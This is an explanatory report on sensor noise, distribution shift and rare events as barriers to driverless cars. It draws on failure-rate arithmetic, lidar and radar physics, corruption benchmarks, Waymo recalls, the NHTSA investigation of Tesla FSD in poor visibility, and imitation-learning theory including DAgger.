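# Sensor noise, distribution shift and rare events as barriers to unsupervised driving

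## What does a car need before nobody has to watch the road?

Unsupervised driving is driving in which no person, in the car or elsewhere, has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Many cars can already steer, brake and change lanes by themselves on ordinary roads while a person supervises. Driving without that supervision is much harder, and three problems account for much of the added difficulty. Sensors deliver bad data (sensor noise), the road stops resembling the data developers used to train the software (distribution shift), and very unusual things occasionally happen (rare events).

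SAE International, the engineering body that sets many of the car industry's standards, defines the standard vocabulary for how much a car does by itself in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The six levels are no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). It is hard to tell from these names who has to watch the road.

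Up to Level 2, the driver always has to watch the road. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must monitor the surroundings throughout and be ready to take control at any moment, even without warning. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the American carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead in a freeway jam. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software together, does the whole driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may still ask the human to take over, and the human has to respond. A Level 4 system cannot count on anyone responding, so when it can't go on, it has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop. A Level 5 system does the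 same without limits on where or when it can drive. Unsupervised driving means Levels 4 and 5. It can include remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends the car advice or a confirmation without steering it.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for city streets and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. To a passenger, a good Level 2 ride can feel exactly like a Level 4 ride for months, because the two differ only when the software fails. When it fails in the supervised car, somebody brakes, the trip continues, and no crash is recorded.

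### Failures per mile

Engineers express reliability as a failure rate, the number of failures per mile driven. They first have to define a failure, because rescues, scraped bumpers and deaths occur at rates that differ by orders of magnitude. The mildest of these is the rescue, in which a supervising driver takes over to prevent something worse.

If a system needs a human to intervene once every 10,000 miles on average, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year will step in about once every ten months. If these interventions come at random, the owner has roughly a 30% chance of going a whole year without one, and might understandably conclude that the car drives itself. A fleet that drives a million miles a day on the same software would need 100 interventions a day, with nobody in the driver's seat to make them.

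A driverless fleet could plausibly cover a million miles a day. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A fleet of that size would reach a million miles a day if each car averaged 50.

People in the field often count reliability in nines. One failure in 10,000 miles is four nines, because 99.99% of miles pass without a failure. "Another nine" is 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 miles. That adds only 0.009 percentage points, but it requires eliminating nine out of every ten remaining failures.

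| Miles per failure | Nines | One owner, 12,000 miles a year | Fleet, 1 million miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | one in 10 months | 100 a day |
| 100,000 | 5 | one in 8 years | 10 a day |
| 1 million | 6 | one in 83 years | 1 a day |
| 10 million | 7 | one in 830 years | one in 10 days |
| 100 million | 8 | one in 8,300 years | one in 100 days |

Somewhere around the fifth nine, personal experience stops being informative. An owner cannot tell a car that fails every 100,000 miles from one that fails every 10 million, because either will probably behave perfectly for as long as the owner keeps it. The fleet operator sees the difference within a day or two. (The count of nines also depends on the unit. The same car scores slightly better per kilometre than per mile, so nines are comparable only between figures that use the same one.)

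How much better does the software have to get before the supervisor can leave? Write *f* for the software's failure rate per mile and *c* for the share of failures that the supervising driver catches. With the driver in place, the rate of uncaught failures is

*f* × (1 − *c*)

and without the driver it is simply *f*. Let *f* be one in 10,000 miles and let the driver catch 99% of failures. Then one failure per million miles gets through. Take the driver out and the rate becomes one per 10,000 miles, a hundred times worse, though nobody has changed a line of code. The software needs two more nines just to get back to where the pair of them stood. The 99% is only an illustration, and the real share is probably not constant either: a person who has not had to step in for ten months is likely to watch less closely than one who had to this morning. But the formula does explain why a good crash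 record under supervision cannot simply carry over to driving without it. That record belongs to the software and the human together.

### From sensors to steering

Failures can start anywhere between the sensors and the wheels. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture colour and texture, so they can pick up signs, brake lights and hand signals, but they give distance only indirectly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points at measured distances. Radar works similarly with radio waves. Its picture is coarse, but it measures speed directly, and rain and fog weaken it less.

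Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions* reduces the software's job to four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do. These match the usual division into stages fairly closely. Perception turns raw measurements into a description of the surroundings, such as a van 40 metres ahead, a cyclist on the right and a lane edge on the left. It also locates the car, often by matching the scene to a detailed map. Prediction estimates a few possible paths for each road user over the next several seconds, with a probability for each. For example, the cyclist will most likely ride straight on, but may swing out around a parked car. Planning uses this information to choose the car's path and speed, and control converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole loop runs many times a second.

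A perception error does not always affect how the car drives. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, note that misclassifying an object in one camera frame may hardly matter, while misclassifying it over a sequence of frames can be dangerous. There is less room for error in prediction. They argue that when a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing, a small error in the predicted path can cause a false alarm and make the car overcautious, or cause a missed alarm and a crash.

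In a modular design, engineers build the stages separately and specify what passes from one to the next. In an end-to-end design, one neural network takes in sensor data and outputs either a path or steering and speed commands. Developers train it as a whole, largely on recordings of human driving.

The argument for end-to-end learning is that modular systems lose information when one module passes its output to the next. If the description of the scene has no entry for "worker holding a sign but looking the other way", the planner never receives that fact, however clearly the camera recorded it. In an end-to-end network, any cue in the image can in principle influence the steering.

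The case against a single large network is mostly that its faults are harder to find and repair. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo explained that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a perception fault. The second is a planning fault, which better cone detection would not fix. When perception and planning are separate stages, engineers can check what perception reported at that moment. In a single large network, it is much harder to separate the two.

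In practice, the two designs differ in degree. Developers can train a network end to end and still have it output a list of detected objects for checking. Neither design solves the shortage of examples of the situations that matter most.

### Where the car is meant to drive

A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of places, speeds, weather conditions and times of day in which its developer intends it to drive. A failure rate is meaningful only for a particular ODD, because one failure per million miles on dry suburban streets implies very little about how often the system would fail on a snowy mountain pass.

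Operators can gain reliability without improving the software by shrinking the domain in which their cars drive, which removes some of the situations that cause failures. After one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026, while a permanent remedy was still in development (NHTSA, 2026). In November, Waymo stopped driving on all US freeways, after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways.

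Shrinking the operational design domain (ODD) has limits, though. Rain can start in the middle of a trip, so the system has to detect that it is leaving its domain and respond safely. An ODD can also list only conditions that somebody thought of and that the operator can check, so an operator can exclude snow or the hours after midnight, but not a confused flagger.

### Noise, shift and rarity in one scene

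Picture a car coming up to a lane closure at night in the rain.

Water on the camera lens smears the cones into orange streaks, and raindrops scatter some of the lidar pulses. These measurement errors are called sensor noise. The closure itself may be ordinary, and the same car might pass it without trouble on a dry afternoon.

Even with a clean lens and no rain, a car can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. For example, a contractor might set out cones in a pattern that is not in the training data, such as a long diagonal that cuts across two painted lanes and ends at a gap in the kerb. The software may detect every cone and still get wrong which side of the line of cones is open. The training examples came from a distribution *P*, and the situations on the road come from another distribution *Q*. A test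 score on held-out examples from *P* is evidence about performance on *P*. How well it predicts performance on *Q* depends on how much the two distributions differ, which the score doesn't measure.

Finally, a rare event is a situation that matters for safety but occurs so seldom that driving data contain few or no examples of it. For example, a car may see the cones clearly and have trained on many like them, but a worker beside them is waving traffic over the centre line into the oncoming lane. The right response is to enter that lane, which nearly all the other examples train the car to avoid, but only if the worker has actually stopped the oncoming traffic. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a similar case, a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic by hand and something then temporarily obstructed the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving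 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

Sensor noise, distribution shift and rare events overlap. Rain adds noise, but if developers collected most of their data in Arizona, rainy images are also a shift. It is still worth separating shift from rarity, because either can occur without the other. A car that learned to drive in Phoenix and then goes to London meets left-hand traffic on every street. A worker's odd hand signal may be just as rare on the training roads as on the roads where the car is used. A heated, self-cleaning lens helps when rain smears the camera's view of traffic cones, and a few thousand recordings of diagonal lane closures would probably help with that unfamiliar layout, but neither does much to help the car interpret the worker's signal.

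Rare events matter because there are so many kinds of them. Each situation in this "long tail" is rare, but together they make up much of the risk. Suppose 10,000 different situations defeat a system, and each comes up once in 100 million miles. Hardly any driver will ever meet a given one, but together they come up once every 10,000 miles, which is how often the owner's excellent car needs rescuing.

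### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) used the company's latest recalls to put its fleet at what appears to be 4,488 vehicles. Waymo lists 15 cities, 13 served through its app, with Las Vegas still admitting riders gradually, and Austin and Atlanta served through Uber. Stumpf put its paid rides in October at more than half a million a week. Tesla is far smaller. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported that figure from the company's AI chief, who said in July that Tesla had passed it. Waymo gives its own total as more than 200 million miles. Tesla also added Tampa and Orlando in July, but Electrek called its active fleet extremely limited. The Chinese operators WeRide and Pony.ai are expanding abroad,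 and Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) counted both as serious competitors to Waymo.

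## How do weather, glare and failing sensors cause driving errors?

Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions because they measure different things. A low sun can wash out a camera image while barely affecting lidar or radar. Thick fog blocks both cameras and lidar but hardly affects radar. Whether a bad measurement causes a driving error also depends on how the software handles it, and having a second, working sensor helps less than one might expect.

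### What the sensors measure

Each pixel in a camera counts the photons that reach it during a short exposure, and the count sets its brightness. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should receive *N* of them will typically be off by about √*N*. The error is about 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100, which is why night images look grainy. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. Aher's *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving videos from Michigan, used a night exposure of 1/40 of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 34 centimetres.

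Glare exposes the camera to too much light. A pixel can hold only so much charge, and once sunlight has filled it, it appears white regardless of what was in front of it. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and lowers the contrast elsewhere in the image. Dirt and water drops are too close to the lens to be in focus, so they show up as blurry patches that can easily cover a pedestrian.

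In clear air, the echo of a lidar pulse from a target that fills the beam weakens with the square of the distance. Fog adds an exponential loss:

received power ∝ exp(−2*aR*) / *R*²

Here *R* is the distance and *a* is the rate per metre at which fog absorbs light or scatters it out of the beam. The factor of 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. Meteorologists define visibility, *V*, as roughly the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast against the sky. So exp(−*aV*) = 0.05, and *a* is about 3/*V*.

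In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the attenuation coefficient *a* is 0.06 per metre. For a target 50 metres away, the exponent is −2 × 0.06 × 50 = −6, so the lidar receives about 0.25% of the signal it would receive in clear air. The echo is as faint as one from the same target a kilometre away on a clear day.

| Visibility | Signal from a target at 50 m, as a share of clear air | Range of a lidar that reaches 200 m in clear air |
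|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 74% | 134 m |
| 200 m | 22% | 70 m |
| 50 m | 0.25% | 31 m |

The last column is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out backscatter. Droplets reflect part of the pulse straight back, most strongly in the first few metres. Their echoes can look like an object just ahead of the car or drown out the echo from a real object behind them. Rain usually weakens the pulse less than thick fog does, but drops and road spray add stray points, and snowflakes are big enough to register individually. A wet road can also reflect the pulse away from the car like a mirror, leaving a hole in the point cloud where the road surface should be.

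Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so the waves pass through with little loss. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, and heavy rain reduces range somewhat. The wavelength also limits resolution, because the width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 10-centimetre antenna therefore gives a beam of about 0.04 radians, or 4 metres across at a distance of 100 metres. That is a little wider than a lane, so a stopped car and a signpost beside it can merge into one echo. Newer "imaging" radars narrow the beam with larger arrays of antennas.

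Radar can also register a ghost vehicle when an echo bounces off a guard rail or the side of a lorry on its way back. Bridges and manhole covers return strong echoes. Software that ignores echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for every bridge may also ignore a lorry that has stopped in the lane.

### From a dark image to the gravel

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the open-source driving simulator CARLA to darken the camera images of a simulated car that also had lidar. One part of the car's network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pavement and so on. In the dark images, it extended the road label onto the gravel beside the carriageway, so the planner received a drivable area wider than the real road. This error might have been harmless on a straight stretch, but at a curve the car steered onto the gravel and failed the route.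 Planning and control may have worked correctly with the inaccurate road area they received.

Faults that covered the whole image, such as darkness or motion blur, tended to make the car drive off the road, while local faults, such as a patch of mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, tended to cause collisions.

A car's perception can also fail by detecting the right thing too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five standard image detectors on the camera view. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 75% while the car still had room to stop comfortably. The team ran 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, then 1,056 harsher ones. Fog and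 low light did the most harm, and partly hidden signs made it worse.

Their formula for the stopping distance, in metres, is

*sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*)

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, a car needs 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25, which is fairly slippery). Set that against the 31 metres that the lidar in the table has left in thick fog. The car could just stop on a dry road, but fog usually comes with a wet one, and there it would have to slow to about 22 mph. So bad weather costs twice: the car detects things later and needs longer to stop.

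### How benchmarks measure the loss

A corruption benchmark damages recorded sensor data in controlled ways and measures how much performance drops. Three benchmarks from 2023 became the model for later ones. All three use nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, and one of them, Robo3D, also uses other datasets.

- RoboBEV, by Xie and colleagues, damages the images from nuScenes' six cameras in eight ways: excess brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, coarse colour, dead cameras and lost frames.
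- Robo3D, by Kong and colleagues, does the same for lidar, with fog, snow, wet ground, missing beams and interference from other lidars among its eight types.
- nuScenes-C, by Dong and colleagues, draws on a list of 27 corruptions that affect cameras, lidar or both, including misalignment between the two.

RoboBEV and Robo3D apply each type at three severity levels, and nuScenes-C at five.

Two numbers summarise the results. Let *A*(*i*, *s*) be a model's score, between 0 and 1, under corruption *i* at severity *s*. The corruption error compares the model's total error with that of a fixed reference model:

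CE(*i*) = Σ [1 − *A*(*i*, *s*)] / Σ [1 − *A*ref(*i*, *s*)]

with both sums running over the severity levels. Averaging over all corruption types gives the mean corruption error. Below 100%, the model beats the reference. The resilience rate compares the model with its own score on clean data:

RR(*i*) = Σ *A*(*i*, *s*) / (*S* × *A*clean)

where *S* is the number of severity levels. Again, the benchmark averages over all types.

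Corruption error and resilience rate can rank models differently. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several networks that turn camera images into an overhead map of nearby vehicles. The score is the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas, as a percentage of their combined area. In simulated snow, SimpleBEV drops from 55.7 to 17.4 and GaussianLSS from 42.8 to 16.1. SimpleBEV has the lower corruption error (92% against 94%), measured relative to an older network, LSS. But GaussianLSS has the higher resilience rate, because it keeps 38% of its original score and SimpleBEV keeps 31%. Corruption error matters more for a car in the snow, since a high resilience rate may only mean that a model was mediocre to begin with.

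RoboBEV found that models that scored better on clean data mostly scored better on corrupted data as well, although the share of their clean score that they kept varied widely. Robo3D found that leading lidar models were also vulnerable to corrupted data. Dong and colleagues compared 24 detectors and found that motion-related corruptions reduced performance the most. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and detectors that combined cameras with lidar were more robust.

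### Recognising, repairing and driving with bad data

A car that can detect a bad camera image can at least slow down. Aher's DRIVE-C tests this kind of detection. It takes ten clean clips of about four seconds each and applies 12 kinds of camera damage at five severities, which makes 600 damaged clips. Each has a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1, calculated from the type and severity of the damage. A baseline network estimated this value poorly from the images, with a correlation of 0.34. It tracked underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73) fairly well, but not poor focus (0.12) or sensor noise (−0.16). It also rated the clean clips at only 0.38 on average, against 0.28 for the damaged ones. A car that relied on it would either slow down constantly or miss most of the damage. However, the test covered only one weak baseline and ten short scenes from two days of filming, and a better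 network would presumably give more accurate estimates.

Zhuo and colleagues instead try to repair the damage with an add-on, RESBev, which predicts the current overhead map from the previous one and the car's own movement. It then adds whatever in the damaged new data fits the prediction. They trained it on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack. The test included types of damage absent from training: snow, dead cameras, noise, darkness and a third attack. Excluding the attack, the unseen damage cut the score of LSS from 33.0 to an average of 9.3, and RESBev brought it back to 28.3. For a stronger network, BEVFormer, the score fell from 46.7 to an average of 26.3, and RESBev raised that average to 39.4.

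Those are large gains, but the scores are suspiciously similar across types of damage. With RESBev attached, LSS scores between 28.27 and 28.39 under all seven kinds of natural damage, whether the images are too bright or up to four of the six cameras are dead. This suggests that most of the repaired map comes from the prediction rather than the current images. A version using only the prediction supports this, scoring 26.7 on the damage types used in training, against 29.0 for the full system. Predicting from the past works well for parked cars and steady traffic but, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show a car that has just pulled out of a side street. Such a car matters most, but missing it barely lowers the overlap score, since most vehicles in a scene were already there half a second earlier.

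*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboDriveBench, a benchmark that scores a driving model's planned path. It applies six kinds of sensor damage at three severities to 250 nuScenes scenes, and five further tests garble the text instructions that some models take. Its main safety measure divides the collision rate on damaged data by the rate on clean data, and adds a penalty for unusable outputs. This ratio needs to be read alongside the absolute collision rates. UniAD, a camera-only end-to-end network, reached 908% under motion blur, where its planned paths collided in 1.18% of cases, compared with 0.13% on clean data. Another model, OpenEMMA, stayed at about 100% or below in every condition, but only because its collision rate on clean data was already 0.58%.

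Liao and colleagues also ran their own model with and without extra sensors, which is close to a direct test of their value. Fog raised the average path error of the camera-only version from 0.43 to 0.62 metres. With lidar and radar added, it went only from 0.39 to 0.41. Darkness gave a less comfortable result. The benchmark leaves lidar data untouched in the dark, since lidar brings its own light, yet the collision rate of the multi-sensor version rose from 0.14% to 0.25%, its worst result in any of the six conditions. The car had good lidar data and the model did not make full use of it. (Test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model during use, brought the rate down to 0.19%.)

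Unlike in these tests, Tao and colleagues had the car drive, in closed loop, on a CARLA benchmark of 36 long routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

| Method | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
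| TransFuser (learned weights) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Tao and colleagues' method | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With the camera damaged, a car that gave equal weight to its camera and lidar scored 14.7, and a car with only the damaged camera scored 18.4. The gap is within the spread between runs, but adding a working lidar did not help. Equal weighting mixes the camera's bad data with the lidar's good data. TransFuser, an established network that learns how to combine data from the two sensors, does much better, but its weights depend on what the data contain, not on whether each sensor is working.

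The new method estimates reliability separately for each small region of each sensor's data. During training, the software that adds damage to the data also records its location, so the network can learn to recognise damage. While driving, the method gives unreliable regions less weight and then decides how much to rely on each sensor overall, so it can still use the clean half of a half-muddied image. It scored 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser, though scores varied by 5 to 7 points over only three runs. But a colour shift barely changed its reliability estimate, and when a sensor's signal disappears completely, there are no reliable regions left to use.

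### What synthetic damage leaves out

All of these results rest on artificial damage, much of it crude. Zhuo and colleagues simulated snow by drawing random flakes over a clear image and reducing its contrast, which leaves the lane markings visible and adds no snowbanks to narrow the road. They simulated darkness by multiplying every pixel by a number below one, which adds neither the grain of a real night image nor the glare of oncoming headlights. Tao and colleagues say that real faults may differ from their simulated ones in texture, persistence over time and spatial pattern.

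Real weather also changes several things at once. Rain wets the lens, scatters lidar pulses, lengthens braking distances, and makes pedestrians hurry across the road under umbrellas. A benchmark that damages one sensor at a time in a recording of dry-weather traffic captures only the first two effects, and only separately. Benchmark averages also don't reflect how often each condition occurs. They give fog and dead cameras equal weight, but a fleet in Phoenix may encounter a dusty lens every day and fog once a year. Mean corruption error is therefore useful for comparing two models, but not for estimating failures per mile.

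### How much does a second sensor help?

Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a lidar also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Adding the second sensor makes a miss 1,000 times less likely, an improvement that would probably take years to achieve by refining the first.

Misses are rarely independent, though. Reliability engineers call the exception a common-cause failure: one event that disables several components at once. If *p* is the miss rate of each sensor and *b* is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint miss rate is

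*bp* + [(1 − *b*)*p*]²

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *b* at a tenth, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The car therefore misses about one obstacle in 10,000, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would barely reduce this rate, because it would shrink only the second term. Even if only one miss in 1,000 had a common cause, the joint rate would be double the independent one.

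A single cause can impair several sensors at once. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and spray from a lorry can coat both. Sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or a computer. The least visible shared cause is probably the software, because engineers usually train the camera and lidar networks on the same drives, and both networks may miss an object that was absent from those drives. Radar is valuable mainly because fog and glare, which impair the other sensors, hardly affect it. No sensor can prevent an error that occurs after detection, as in the flooded-road case behind one of Waymo's recalls, where the car had detected the water.

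The calculation also assumes that the car reacts whenever either sensor reports an obstacle. Under that rule, the sensors' miss rates multiply, but their false alarm rates add. If each sensor reports a nonexistent obstacle once in 1,000 miles, the car brakes for nothing about twice in 1,000 miles, and another vehicle may hit it from behind. If the car reacts only when both sensors report an obstacle, false alarms nearly disappear, but the car misses any obstacle that either sensor misses, about two in 1,000, which is worse than with one sensor alone.

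### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, while Waymo and most Chinese developers combine several kinds of sensor. The best technical argument for Tesla's choice is the trade-off between missing real objects and detecting phantom ones. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that driving becomes less safe when sensors disagree, because the software must choose which one to rely on. The equal-weight result in Tao and colleagues' test shows that this concern is justified. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car sold, so they can collect data from millions of drivers. Another argument for cameras is that people drive by sight, on roads designed for it.

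When the sun saturates a pixel or fog removes the contrast, the information is missing from the image and no amount of training can restore it. Another kind of sensor may still capture it, which is the physical argument for using several. Disagreement between sensors can also be a useful warning, which a car with only one type never gets. Tao and colleagues' reliability weighting suggests that such conflicts are at least partly solvable. The cost argument against extra sensors has weakened too. An AI-generated Chinese commentary, 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, puts the price of car lidar in the thousands of yuan, or hundreds of dollars, and notes that models priced around 100,000 yuan now carry it. Even Musk may agree in principle. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays an Electrek story, reports that he conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with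 cameras would beat cameras alone, but insisted that no satisfactory radar was available.

Combining several types of sensor has physical advantages, but physics does not rule out a safe camera-only car. Human drivers cannot see through fog either, so they slow down and sometimes pull over. A camera-only car could do the same, though it would be out of service more often. It would have to recognise early that it can no longer see well enough. The quality of that self-check, which US regulators are examining at Tesla, then matters more than the choice of sensors.

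### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 system, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the count was nine. One of the crashes, in November 2023, killed a person whom Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* identifies as a pedestrian.

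When Tesla dropped radar, it added software meant to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved version the day after it reported the fatal crash, and its own analysis found that this version might have made a difference in three of the nine cases.

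On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA said it would also examine six more recent incidents. The nine crashes are of little use for estimating a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare, and NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's crash data led to under-reporting.

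The latest official step on record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, including one for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets this request as aimed at the decision to remove radar. That may be so, but the defect that NHTSA formally alleges is narrower, a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. Better software might conceivably fix it without radar.

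In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare. If this means working from the sensor's raw counts, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not from a saturated pixel. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. It has also asked why Tesla changed the degraded-vision warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and what detection ability Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

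Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The 5 December commentary by 试驾备忘录 discusses the investigation but does not mention an outcome. A driverless car with the same weakness would have no driver to warn.

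## What goes wrong when the road differs from the training data?

Distribution shift takes three forms. Scenes may look different from those in the training data, familiar scenes may come up more or less often, or the same scene may call for a different response. The remedies differ, so engineers need to know which form they face.

### Three kinds of shift

Write *x* for what the sensors record and *y* for the right response. The training data follow a joint distribution with two parts:

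*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

*P*(*x*) is how often each scene occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the right response to a given scene.

- The inputs change. Snow hides the lane markings and turns parked cars into white mounds. The car should still steer around a mound, but it looks like no car in the training data.
- The frequencies change. Software that learned in Phoenix has seen cyclists, but in Amsterdam it meets them at nearly every junction. A weakness with cyclists that caused one failure a month might now cause one a day.
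- The right response changes. In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is generally illegal. In a country that drives on the left, the answer changes at almost every junction.

Snow and extra cyclists change what the car sees, *P*(*x*), while local rules change the right response to what it sees, *P*(*y* | *x*). Better cameras don't help when the rules differ, because the junction looks the same in both places, but an engineer can often account for the rule by hand, for instance by storing in the map whether a car may turn on red. Real changes tend to involve both. After heavy snow, drivers follow the tyre tracks instead of the buried lane lines, so the right response changes as well as the image.

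Training on more varied data has not removed the problem. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) concludes that even large general-purpose driving models perform much worse in new domains. It lists road rules, signage and driving habits among the differences between domains.

### How a good average hides the risk

Suppose a system fails once per million miles on familiar roads and once per 10,000 miles, or 100 times per million, on unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of miles that are unfamiliar, the number of failures per million miles is

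(1 − *u*) × 1 + *u* × 100

| Unfamiliar share of miles | Failures per million miles | Share of failures on unfamiliar roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 5% | 6.0 | 84% |
| 20% | 20.8 | 96% |

In its home city, where 1% of miles are unfamiliar, the car looks excellent, although half its failures come from that 1%. In a new city where 20% of miles are unfamiliar, the same software fails about ten times as often. More work on familiar roads would hardly help there. Halving the failure rate on familiar roads cuts failures from 2.0 to 1.5 in the home city, but only from 20.8 to 20.4 in the new one.

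The home record contains no information about *u* in the new city. The operator has to drive there to find out.

### Why errors compound in driving

A self-driving car's mistakes change what its sensors record next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't affect the next photo it receives. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it is in a position that human drivers are rarely in, so recordings of human driving contain few examples of how to get back. The next steering command is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further. In this way, the car's own errors can cause distribution shift even on a road that is well covered in its training data.

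Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a system trained to copy an expert errs with probability *ε* per step in the situations the expert gets into, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps of its own driving can grow as fast as *T*²*ε*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version of the argument. The chance of making the first mistake at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1). If the system never recovers and gets every remaining step wrong, it makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes in all. Summing over *t*, weighted by these probabilities, gives an expected total of roughly *εT*²/2 as long as *εT* is small.

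A network that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong will average 0.01 mistakes in ten seconds and 0.1 in a hundred seconds if its mistakes are independent. If the first mistake instead puts the car in a situation so unfamiliar that the network gets every later decision wrong, the averages rise to about 0.5 and 48. Driving ten times as long then produces nearly a hundred times as many mistakes. This is a worst case, since real cars recover from most small errors, but it shows why a low error rate on recorded human driving is weak evidence of how a network will drive.

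### Corrections along the learner's own path

The obvious remedy is to show the network how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Train a network on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
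3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The extra penalty from the network's mistakes then grows linearly with *T*, as *uTε*. Here *ε* is the error rate on the network's own path, and *u* (unrelated to the *u* above) is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. The guarantee depends on *u* being small, meaning that an expert could recover within a few steps. An expert could do so after drifting towards the kerb, but not after pulling out in front of a lorry. When mistakes are irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the growth is quadratic again.

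Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A very simple controller steered from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Training on more laps driven by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

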